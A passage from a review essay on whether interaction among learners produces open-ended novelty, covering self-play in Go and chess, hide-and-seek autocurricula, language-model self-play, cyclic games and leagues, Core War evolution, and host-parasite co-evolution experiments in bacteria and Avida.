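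The group can agree to fine anyone who overfishes, and a fine of $1,500 makes taking the extra tonne unprofitable. But somebody has to patrol the fishery and impose the fines, and every crew would rather leave that work to the others, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. The group could also punish crews that skip their patrols, but then somebody has to check that the punishment happens. Leibo and colleagues suggest that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, in which solving one creates another elsewhere. If they are right, a group could keep creating larger and larger problems for itself without any outside rival.

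The evidence covers only the first steps. In earlier simulations, some agents learned to punish others who took too much from a shared resource. In human societies without a state, researchers have found norms against leaving punishment to others. Leibo and colleagues report no experiment in which learning agents worked through a long series of such dilemmas, and they list how to state the property formally as an open question.

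Some models avoid the regress, for example through the assumption that an agent gives up much less to punish others than to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues reply that this assumption fails where watching for cheats takes a lot of effort, as it often does with shared resources. Even if the regress continues, its later steps may not be new. An agent that has learned the general rule "punish anyone who doesn't do their share" might apply it to patrols, to checks on patrols and to every level after that.

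In more recent work, a long arms race is still a hypothesis. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) give each agent a set of artificial genes. An agent's reward includes the other agents' rewards, weighted by *h*, the share of genes they have in common. Two agents can then be partly allies and partly rivals, and the balance could shift as the population changes. In the experiments, agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. Agents that could tell their opponents apart learned to cooperate when *h* was greater than *c*/*b*, which matches a rule from evolutionary biology, but this stable pattern of behaviour is not yet an arms race.

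Rosseau and colleagues say that an autocurriculum could in theory support unbounded innovation, limited only by the environment's strategy space and the agents' capacity to learn. In practice, both limits matter a great deal.

### What self-play found in Go and chess

In board games the rules fix the strategy space exactly. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that started with random moves and learned from no human games. Before each move it looks ahead through 1,600 simulations guided by a neural network. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose unaided, so training pushes the network towards the search's choices. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

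(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π_a log *p*_a.

Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. For each move *a*, the network gives a probability *p*_a and the search gives a probability π_a. The improved network then guides both players in later games, so the learner and its opponent improve together.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games, and beat a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11.

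During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences of professional Go, and later dropped some of them. After 10 hours it tended to play a weak corner move. After 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals often play, and it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It learned ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn.

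*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go and trained for 700,000 steps on each game. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours. It discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings during training, but by the end it had stopped playing some of those it had played most often midway.

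*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that AlphaZero adopted the basic openings quickly, between steps 25,000 and 60,000, and then refined them as it played new games. The copies playing the training games received the newest network every 1,000 steps, so they had changed about 25 times before AlphaZero began to adopt these openings. The study notes that the adoption would happen earlier or later in training if the updates came at a different rate. This fits the idea that a changing opponent drives the learning, but each update improved the search as well as the opponent.

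The dropped openings are weaker evidence for endless novelty than they may seem. Leibo and colleagues presume that AlphaZero dropped them because they were not the best choices. If so, AlphaZero was correcting its mistakes in a game whose best moves never changed, and such corrections end when no mistakes are left. It is also debatable whether AlphaGo Zero had another learner to play against. Silver and Hassabis (2017) call it "its own teacher" in *AlphaGo Zero*, and both players used the same network. On the strict reading, which requires separate agents with their own rewards, its success doesn't count as learning from others.

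Changing the rules of chess gave the same algorithm, AlphaZero, new strategies and tactics to discover. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers trained it for a million steps on variants of chess, including one in which players could capture their own pieces and another in which stalemate counted as a win. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik helped assess the games, which contained strategic and tactical themes that don't arise in ordinary chess. AlphaZero found these themes through self-play, but people had to invent the rules that made them possible.

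### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum outside board games is the simulated hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020). One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a physics simulator with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

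Each game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns reward during that phase. After that, each hider gets +1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

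All the agents shared one policy and trained by self-play. They went through six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
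| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before they build | After box surfing |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so box surfing surprised them. Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move the box along with it.

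With the standard settings, the agents took 132 million games and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the rounded figures in the table. Box surfing appeared after 380 million games, or about 91 billion time steps. Runs that used much less data per update never reached ramp defence.

The variety of strategies depended as much on the world the researchers had built as on the rivals. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had only one member. Without the walls, only four appeared with teams of one to three, and only two with teams of one. When the boxes and starting positions were also the same in every game, the hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as moving shields. The agents had learning rivals in all of these runs, so rivals alone did not determine how many strategies appeared.

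#### The comparison with curiosity

Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others that had no rivals and earned reward only for reaching new or rarely visited situations. The results depended on how the researchers defined a situation. A single agent rewarded for new box positions moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When the definition also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything that up to three agents could observe, the agents moved boxes much less. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better with the full observations. With competition, the researchers didn't have to make this choice, because a box became important as soon as it helped one team against the other.

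The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning rivals, because the two groups of agents also had different rewards, and either the rivals or the hide-and-seek reward could explain the difference. The researchers also confined the curious agents' starting positions to a quarter of the play area, to give them more to explore, and removed the ramps when training them for four of the five transfer tests described below. A cleaner experiment would compare hiders trained against seekers that never change with hiders trained against seekers that learn, using the same reward for both. The comparison does show that competition steered agents towards useful objects without anyone telling them which objects mattered.

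#### The transfer tests

To find out whether the agents had learned anything of wider use, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks:

- Object counting: watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way.
- Lock and return: find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point.
- Sequential lock: lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover.
- Construction from a blueprint: put boxes on marked sites.
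- Shelter construction: build a shelter around a cylinder.

Agents that had trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than curious agents and agents starting from scratch on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from a blueprint. They did slightly worse than the curious agents on object counting. They ended up no better than agents starting from scratch on shelter construction and took slightly longer to reach that level, even though they had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters.

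Later stages of hide-and-seek didn't consistently produce more capable agents, either. Agents from the sixth stage were 20% better at lock and return than agents from the first. But first-stage agents were the best at object counting and, despite never having used a tool, did about as well as later agents at the two building tasks. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to carry over.

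"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" acknowledges that the strategy space of its hide-and-seek environment is bounded, and that agents probably won't get past the six stages unless somebody changes the environment. Judged by whether more computing power keeps producing new tasks, hide-and-seek was a productive source that ran out.

### Language models that play against themselves

Researchers have since applied self-play to language models, hoping that the reasoning they practise in games will carry over to other problems. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent study because it tests both this transfer and training against fixed opponents. One model plays both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation. It reasons in words before each move, and its reward depends only on the game's result.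 The training uses no mathematics problems or worked answers.

Some roles are easier than others, since the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. The training program therefore keeps a running average *b* of the reward for each role in each game:

*b* ← α*b* + (1 − α)*R*, and *A* = *R* − *b*.

Here *R* is the latest result, α sets how slowly the average changes, and *A* is the advantage used for learning. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

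Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each on eight H100 processors. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The middle column is for models trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
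| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains were large for the two Qwen base models, which had not yet been trained to reason or follow instructions, and much smaller for the last two models, which had. Self-play may therefore have brought out the base models' existing abilities more than it added new ones.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Performance collapsed when the opponent made random moves, which suggests that practising the game format was not enough. Training against either of two fixed language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and self-play reached higher scores. The researchers conclude that a model can exploit a few weaknesses in a fixed opponent but has to reason against one that keeps adapting.

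That conclusion is plausible, but their win rates allow another explanation. Against one of the fixed opponents, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner won no games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. At first it was like the beginner facing a grandmaster, so self-play may have done better partly because its opponent was the right strength from the start. The later plateau was not caused by a lack of wins and losses to learn from, because at a win rate of 62.5% the rewards still varied almost as much as they could. Training against a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength would help separate the benefit of a matched opponent from the benefit of one that learns.

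In self-play, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the opponent got harder as the model improved, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games. They limited training to 400 steps after analysing when it converged, so the experiment shows a substantial gain over a short run but gives little reason to expect further gains. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are also small enough for a computer to solve completely.

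A similar method, MARSHAL, includes cooperation. According to *One Model, All Roles* (2026), it uses tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that MARSHAL's benefits carried over to multi-agent reasoning tasks. The survey also warns that progress in multi-agent games can reverse, and that tests against a fixed set of opponents can give misleading results.

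Opponents that don't learn can still be useful in training. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training agents to play a card game with chance and hidden information, with 1.25 million games per run. The agents played against a mixture of their own saved copies and fixed opponents. One recipe guaranteed a minimum share of games against the fixed opponents, and its agents never played mostly against their own copies. They did best on all three measures against outside opponents, but their average rank was only 17.7 out of 20 in a playoff among the trained agents. Agents trained with the same pool of opponents but no guaranteed minimum played mostly against their own copies. This prepared them poorly for opponents from outside the league, and they did worst of all against language models.

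## When interaction between learners stops producing anything new

The hide-and-seek agents stopped producing new strategies because they reached the limits of their simulated world. Learners can also stop producing anything new while they are still changing, even in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors.

### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

Suppose a learner trains only against the latest copy of itself. If the copy always plays rock, the best response is paper. The next copy plays paper, so the best response becomes scissors, and after that it is rock again. The learner keeps changing its policy, but every third change returns it to where it began. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". The same thing can happen in larger games if a learner forgets how to beat its earlier versions, because old strategies then start to work again.

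The usual remedy is fictitious play, in which the learner trains against all its earlier copies. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the number of times it has chosen rock, paper and scissors so far, and let *n* be their total. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the average rewards against a random choice from this history are:

rock: (*s* − *p*)/*n*; paper: (*r* − *s*)/*n*; scissors: (*p* − *r*)/*n*

A learner that starts with rock, and switches only when another move does strictly better, will play one rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks, twelve papers and so on. It keeps repeating the same cycle, but more slowly each time and for less benefit. After 19 moves, the best response earns 0.21 per game on average against the history. After 15,151 moves, it earns less than 0.007, and rock, paper and scissors each make up a third of the history, to within one percentage point.

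Choosing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of this game, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Once the learner that remembers everything plays this way, it has nothing more to learn because there is no better response left to find. The forgetful learner keeps changing its play without producing anything new.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games also reward skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, studied games in which two players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that every such game is the sum of a skill part and a cyclic part.

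The table uses invented results for three policies to show how to find the two parts. Each number is the row policy's average result against the column policy, from +1 if the row policy always wins to −1 if it always loses.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

A policy's skill score is its row average. In the skill part of the game, the result of a match is the difference between the two scores, so A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and A beats C by 0.4. Subtracting these from the real results leaves +0.5 for A against B, +0.5 for B against C and −0.5 for A against C. This remainder is the cyclic part, which is rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs.

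Self-play can make a learner less skilled in a game like this. Only C beats A, so a learner that starts with A and trains against its latest copy will switch to C, and its skill score will fall from +0.2 to −0.2. It will then switch to B and then back to A.

In a pure game of skill, which has no cyclic part, a policy that beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play makes steady progress. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the best policy in such a game is the same whatever the opponent. A learning opponent can still help by staying close enough in strength to provide a signal, but it doesn't add anything more to learn, and progress ends at the most skilful policy.

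Real games contain both parts. Leibo and colleagues mention an analysis that found cycles even in Go, among versions of AlphaGo and an earlier program called Zen.

### Why variety narrows as skill rises

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play very well and few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle because there is an enormous number of mediocre strategies with different strengths and weaknesses.

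Czarnecki and colleagues show how wide the middle can be by imagining players who use their early moves to send each other ID numbers. Each player then looks up in a table which of the two should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one long cycle through all the ID numbers. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰¹. Tic-tac-toe allows only 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies.

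A learner could follow the cycle in Go, switching to a new strategy at each step, for longer than any computer will ever run without becoming a better player. So the number of strategies a game allows is a poor guide to how much a learner can improve by playing it.

Czarnecki and colleagues also looked for the shape in nine real games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of them, they collected about 1,000 players by running search programs at different strengths, some of them set up to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contained every player used in the equilibrium mixture, the next contained those used in the equilibrium of the remaining players, and so on. The layers were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the top.

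Colonel Blotto is a zero-sum game that doesn't have this shape. Each player divides a limited force among several areas, and whoever sends more to an area wins it. The layers kept growing as skill rose, because a player needs to mix more strategies to remain unpredictable. But in games shaped like spinning tops, learners encounter fewer distinct styles of play as they improve, so their opponents offer them fewer new tasks.

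### What a league of past opponents can do

The narrowing also explains why keeping a population of opponents helps. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a small group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with one that beat the whole group on average. Small groups cycled, but once the group exceeded a critical size, training converged on the strongest strategies in almost every real game. In the disc game, an artificial game that is purely cyclic, no group size stopped the cycling.

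A large enough group works because it can contain a complete layer. If a learner's opponents include rock, paper and scissors, the only way to beat all of them is to find a strategy from a higher layer. Nobody knows in advance how large the group has to be. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which looks for the same pattern in real-world chess data, notes that the smallest group that works doesn't always match the size of the largest layer.

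AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used an elaborate version of this idea called a league. Its opponents came from several pools, and some were "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in other agents.

In a large population, the learner can also waste most of its games on old opponents that it beats easily. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a remedy, which is to choose each opponent with a probability proportional to *f*(*P*), where *P* is the learner's chance of beating it. If *f*(*P*) = 1 − *P* and the learner beats its three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it will play them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of its games.

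A league can stop a learner from forgetting and from cycling through the same strategies, but it cannot add anything to the game. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly adds a strategy that does well against the equilibrium mixture of the current population. The population stops growing once it can reproduce the equilibrium of the whole game, which in rock-paper-scissors happens when it contains all three moves.

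They therefore designed a variant that trains each agent only against opponents it already beats or draws with, so that agents build on their strengths. In one of their two test games, it was the only method that expanded the population's range of effective strategies at every step. They warn that it can also produce many specialists, each with a trick that works on only one opponent. The game still limits that range. In their other test game, a version of Colonel Blotto, players divided 10 coins among 3 areas, which can be done in only 66 ways.

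### How co-evolution breaks down

Researchers who simulate evolution encountered these difficulties long before anyone trained a StarCraft league. In a typical experiment, two populations evolve against each other, and each individual's success depends on its results against the other population's current members. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) uses two simple games between "hosts" and "parasites" to show how such arms races fail.

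The first game demonstrated disengagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that neither side receives a useful signal. The hosts and parasites were two populations of 25 strings, each string had 100 bits that all started at zero, and the string with more ones won each contest. Cartlidge and Bullock gave the parasites an advantage by making 75% of their mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites sometimes won every contest. All the parasites then had the same score, and so did all the hosts, so selection could not favor any of them. Both populations lost much of their progress as they drifted back to the proportion of ones that mutation alone would produce. One period of disengagement lasted 250 generations.

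Their remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible. If *x* is a parasite's score as a fraction of the best parasite's score, its fitness is

*f*(*x*, λ) = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ².

Fitness is highest when *x* = λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best parasite has a fitness of 1, while the best parasite has a fitness of only 0.89. With this setting, the populations stayed engaged for the whole run and reached a higher level. But if λ is too low, the contest becomes so easy that both populations tend to stagnate.

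In the other game, hosts tried to match the parasites' bits, and each contest involved either the parasite's ones or its zeros. Under ordinary selection, the hosts cycled between specialising in ones and specialising in zeros. Cartlidge and Bullock tried to prevent this by giving extra credit for beating opponents that few others could beat. Evolution then reached a "mediocre stable state" in which the hosts split into two groups of specialists, which together won about half their contests, and the parasites kept a roughly even mixture of ones and zeros. A host that could handle both kinds of contest would have done better, but none evolved. With the gentler parasites, the hosts did become generalists, which was a better result, but they then stayed generalists and the arms race ended.

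Language models have similar problems. *GameSmith* (2026) notes that once both players are good at tic-tac-toe, self-play games start to end in draws. Each side then gets a reward of zero in every game, so there is no training signal once the players have nothing more to learn from the game.

*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) reports a plateau that looks like a mediocre stable state. A four-billion-parameter model practised negotiation against itself, and its game length and rewards both improved. But after a short period of exploration, the variety of outcomes fell to almost nothing and stayed there. According to the paper, the agents got stuck with poor strategies because there were too many possible conversations to explore well. They had stopped finding better ways to persuade or deceive an opponent, even though such ways still existed.

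### Digital Red Queen

Core War, a programming game from 1984, offers much more room for invention than tic-tac-toe. Players write short programs called warriors, which share the 8,000 memory cells of a simulated computer. Each warrior is written to crash the others and be the last one running. It can scatter harmful instructions through memory or copy itself to many places. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors over many rounds. They named the method after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

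A run starts with one warrior, *w*₀. In round *t*, the method searches for

*w*ₜ = arg max E[Fitness(*w*; {*w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁})],

so each new warrior has to do well in battles against all its predecessors at once. A battle between *N* warriors distributes *N* points evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5.

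In each round, the language model repeatedly edits existing warriors, and the search keeps the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. The results were worse when Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior overall.

#### Robustness and convergence

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat or drew with 96.3% of the human warriors, but each specialist did so against only 27.9% of them on average. Most had probably learned to exploit the one opponent they trained against.

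They then carried out 96 multi-round runs, each starting from a different human warrior. They saved 1,920 archives, which implies 20 rounds per run. To measure the warriors' robustness, they tested each one against 317 human warriors and calculated the share it beat or drew with. The average share rose over the rounds, and one warrior that they singled out as a strong example reached 84.5%.

Training against earlier opponents reduced cycling here too. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three warriors in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. Training against up to ten previous champions produced 77% fewer of these cycles than training against only the latest.

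More surprisingly, separate runs became more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written warriors. These scores grew more similar across runs, and within each run they changed less from one round to the next. The warriors' code, compared using a text-embedding model, stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, though. It showed up only in the combined data from many runs, and the fitted curves suggest that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

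#### Exhaustion or a good design?

Kumar and colleagues compare the result to convergent evolution, such as mammals and insects evolving eyes independently. On this view, the runs were converging on a good general way to play Core War. Both the rise in robustness and the variety of code that produced similar behaviour support this.

Other explanations could account for part of the convergence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changes within a run should shrink anyway, because one new opponent matters less among twenty than among two. The measure of behaviour may also make strong warriors look alike. Two warriors that each beat 28% of the human warriors might beat entirely different ones, but if each beats 80%, at least 60% of the human warriors must lose to both. The same language model also wrote the warriors in every run, and it may favour certain designs. Repeating the experiment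 with several models would test whether it does.

Even if the warriors did find a good general design, finding it could also stop them from producing anything new. A warrior that can already handle almost any opponent has little left to learn from the next one, just as a solitaire Go player has nothing left to learn after finding the ring of stones around the edge.

Each champion stays fixed after its own round, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if all the warriors kept learning. On the strict reading of the claim, these champions don't count as other learners. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work let many warriors evolve at the same time.

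An earlier method, *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), had more encouraging results. Its language models wrote policies for competing agents and produced a wide range of strategies. But two of its three versions deliberately searched for variety, one of them regardless of how well the policies performed, so those two versions' results don't show that competition alone would have kept producing new strategies.

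### Richer societies and longer memories

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that competition has limits, citing the spinning-top result as evidence that novelty stagnates in two-player zero-sum games as skill rises. That claim is too general, given the shape of Colonel Blotto. They also say that existing models of self-organising groups usually converge to a fixed or cyclic equilibrium. Partly for this reason, they think multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation.

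One reply is that learners need a richer social structure than two opponents in a zero-sum game. When agents recognise one another and meet repeatedly, they can return favours. Some can then gain by cheating, so others benefit from detecting cheats, and cheats benefit from evading detection. Agents can also form coalitions, copy successful neighbours and divide up work. At a larger scale, a group can change its members' incentives and decide who interacts with whom, as human institutions do.

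Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each mechanism. Copying often takes less effort than inventing, so imitators can crowd out the innovators they depend on. Lasting relationships can settle into new equilibria. When a group becomes a tightly integrated unit, its members tend to become simpler, as in insect colonies whose specialised castes have smaller brains. The researchers make an exception for human culture, because language lets people store and combine ideas outside any one brain, and because people can move between overlapping groups.

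They expect an artificial system that combines all these mechanisms to be more likely to succeed, but nobody has yet shown that such a system works. Adding cooperation alone is not enough, since the agents that learned to work together in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge got good at its combat scenarios and then stagnated.

Leibo and colleagues gave a related answer in 2019, suggesting that long cultural memory had freed humans from endless cycles. They describe a feedback loop in which a growing population competes for limited resources, which encourages innovation. People copy the innovations that help them survive, so the population grows further. A large population also protects knowledge from accidents, such as the death of the only master of a craft. The loop could continue until the population reaches a limit that no innovation can overcome.

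Memory breaks cycles in both rock-paper-scissors and Core War, but in rock-paper-scissors it also ends the learning. *Digital Red Queen* has a simple form of cultural memory, because each round's search starts from the code of earlier champions, yet its warriors still changed less and less.

Human culture also differs from these games in that its innovations change what it is possible to do next. Leibo and colleagues point to early photosynthesis, which produced most of the atmosphere's oxygen, which later organisms came to depend on. They say human culture likewise keeps producing new "rules of the game". A new chess opening changes which replies work well, but it cannot add a piece or enlarge the board.

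Other learners are therefore not sufficient for open-ended novelty. Premise 1 could still be true, because it needs only one kind of interaction that never stops producing novelty, and human culture remains a candidate. Other learners could also still be necessary, because endless novelty might require both other learners and a world that their innovations can change.

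## Controlled comparisons from biology and simulated evolution

Evolution is the main example behind the claim, because living things have been adapting to one another for billions of years and still produce new forms. It also allows an experiment that the self-play studies lacked, in which researchers keep a rival species from evolving and change nothing else. The learner in these experiments is the whole population rather than a single bacterium, and it changes as its better-adapted members leave more offspring.

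### The Red Queen and the Court Jester

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species has to keep adapting because the species around it do. He thought that each species' improvements made life harder for the species it interacted with, so they all had to keep changing and none gained a lasting advantage. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character who also gave *Digital Red Queen* its name. He was trying to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's risk of extinction did not seem to depend on how long it had existed. According to *Running with the Red Queen*, a review of the idea, biologists had previously pictured evolution as climbing a hill, with a species improving until it suited its surroundings and then changing little until the climate or landscape did.

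In 2001, Anthony Barnosky named the opposing view, that climate and geology drive most evolutionary change, the "Court Jester". Michael Benton argued in 2009 that interactions between species matter most locally and over short periods, while physical change matters most across large regions and over millions of years.

Later fossil studies support this only in part. *Late Cretaceous ammonoids show that drivers of diversification are regionally heterogeneous* found that, in an extinct group of shelled molluscs, having many existing species limited the appearance of new ones mainly within small regions. *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers*, which covers 250 million years of crocodiles and their extinct relatives, found that neither the physical environment nor interactions between species dominated. It also cites evidence that such interactions can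 matter over more than 40 million years.

If Benton is right, evolution supports the claim less than it first appears to, because the claim is about the long run and a changing climate is not a learner. Fossils record only one history, so nobody can check what would have happened if a species' rivals had stayed the same, but researchers can make that kind of comparison in a laboratory.

### A virus and its host

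In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) started twelve identical cultures of a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They transferred 1% of each culture to fresh broth every two days, twelve times. In six cultures, they transferred the bacteria and the virus together, so both could evolve. In the other six, they separated out the virus each time and gave it ten million fresh bacteria of the original strain, so the virus could keep adapting while its host stayed the same.

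At the end, the researchers sequenced the viruses' genomes:

| | Evolving host | Unchanging host |
|---|---|---|
| Average genetic distance from the original virus | 22.7 | 11.1 |
| Average number of sites with mutations | 52.8 | 37.5 |
| Share of genetic variation that lay between cultures | 45% | 6% |

The viruses with an evolving host evolved about twice as far from their ancestor. They also evolved differently in different cultures, while those with an unchanging host evolved in much the same way each time. Most of the extra change was in a few genes that probably help the virus attach to bacteria. Both groups had about the same number of viruses, so population size is unlikely to explain the result.

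*Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens* reports that viruses able to infect many types of host appeared more often when the bacteria evolved too than when the virus had to adapt to unfamiliar bacteria that did not evolve.

These experiments are good evidence that an adapting rival speeds up change and makes it more varied. They provide less evidence about how long this lasts, since Paterson and colleagues' cultures ran for only 24 days. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early experiments with other bacteria and phages in which coevolution stopped after at most one and a half rounds of resistance and counter-adaptation, because the bacteria evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome.

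Cooperative partners can also speed up genetic change. *Synergistic coevolution accelerates genome evolution* describes pairs of *E. coli* strains that could grow only by exchanging amino acids. These strains gained significantly more mutations than strains growing independently.

Unlike a fixed host, an evolving host changes over time, and it changes in response to the virus. Either difference could have sped up the virus's evolution, and Paterson and colleagues' design does not separate their effects.

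### Parasites in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, tested the two separately in Avida, a simulated world where small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The host programs obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. Their only logic instruction was NAND, so they had to build every other function from NANDs. The smallest number of NANDs a function needs is a simple measure of its complexity. NOT needs one, while EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings of bits match, needs five.

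A parasite could infect any host that performed at least one function the parasite also performed, and then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could escape by switching to a function that no nearby parasite performed. Hosts got no more reward for complex functions than for simple ones.

All hosts started with only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 runs with co-evolving parasites and in none without them. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites but more complex than those that never had any.

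#### Why the hosts did not just go in circles

A complex function gave a host no special protection, because a parasite that performed the same function could infect it just as easily. Hosts and parasites could therefore have cycled between two simple functions forever. Zaman and colleagues found that parasites prevented this by evolving to perform four or five functions each. A host that went back to an old function would often meet parasites that could still infect it, so it did better with a function that hosts had not used before, and the unused functions were usually more complex.

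The researchers checked this by removing the variety. They picked a single host mutant that could resist the current parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. This procedure is close to training only against the latest copy of an opponent, while the full parasite population served the same function as a league of opponents.

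#### Rivals that change without responding

In two further experiments, the parasites could not respond to the hosts. One used a frozen mixture of parasites from the midpoint of an earlier run. The other replayed the whole sequence of parasites from an earlier run, updating the mixture every 1,000 time steps. In both experiments, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts that co-evolved with parasites.

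The hide-and-seek and language-model self-play experiments lacked this comparison. The frozen parasites resemble a pool of fixed opponents, and the replayed ones resemble a series of opponents prepared in advance. Neither worked as well as rivals that responded to the learner, which suggests that the response itself matters.

The replay result is less clear than the frozen one. The replayed parasites died out in 30 runs, compared with 12 under co-evolution, which left many hosts without parasites for part of the experiment. Many of these extinctions probably happened because the parasites did not respond to the hosts, but a better-chosen series of opponents might have lasted longer and had a greater effect.

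Co-evolution also made the hosts better at changing. Single mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common as in hosts that evolved without parasites.

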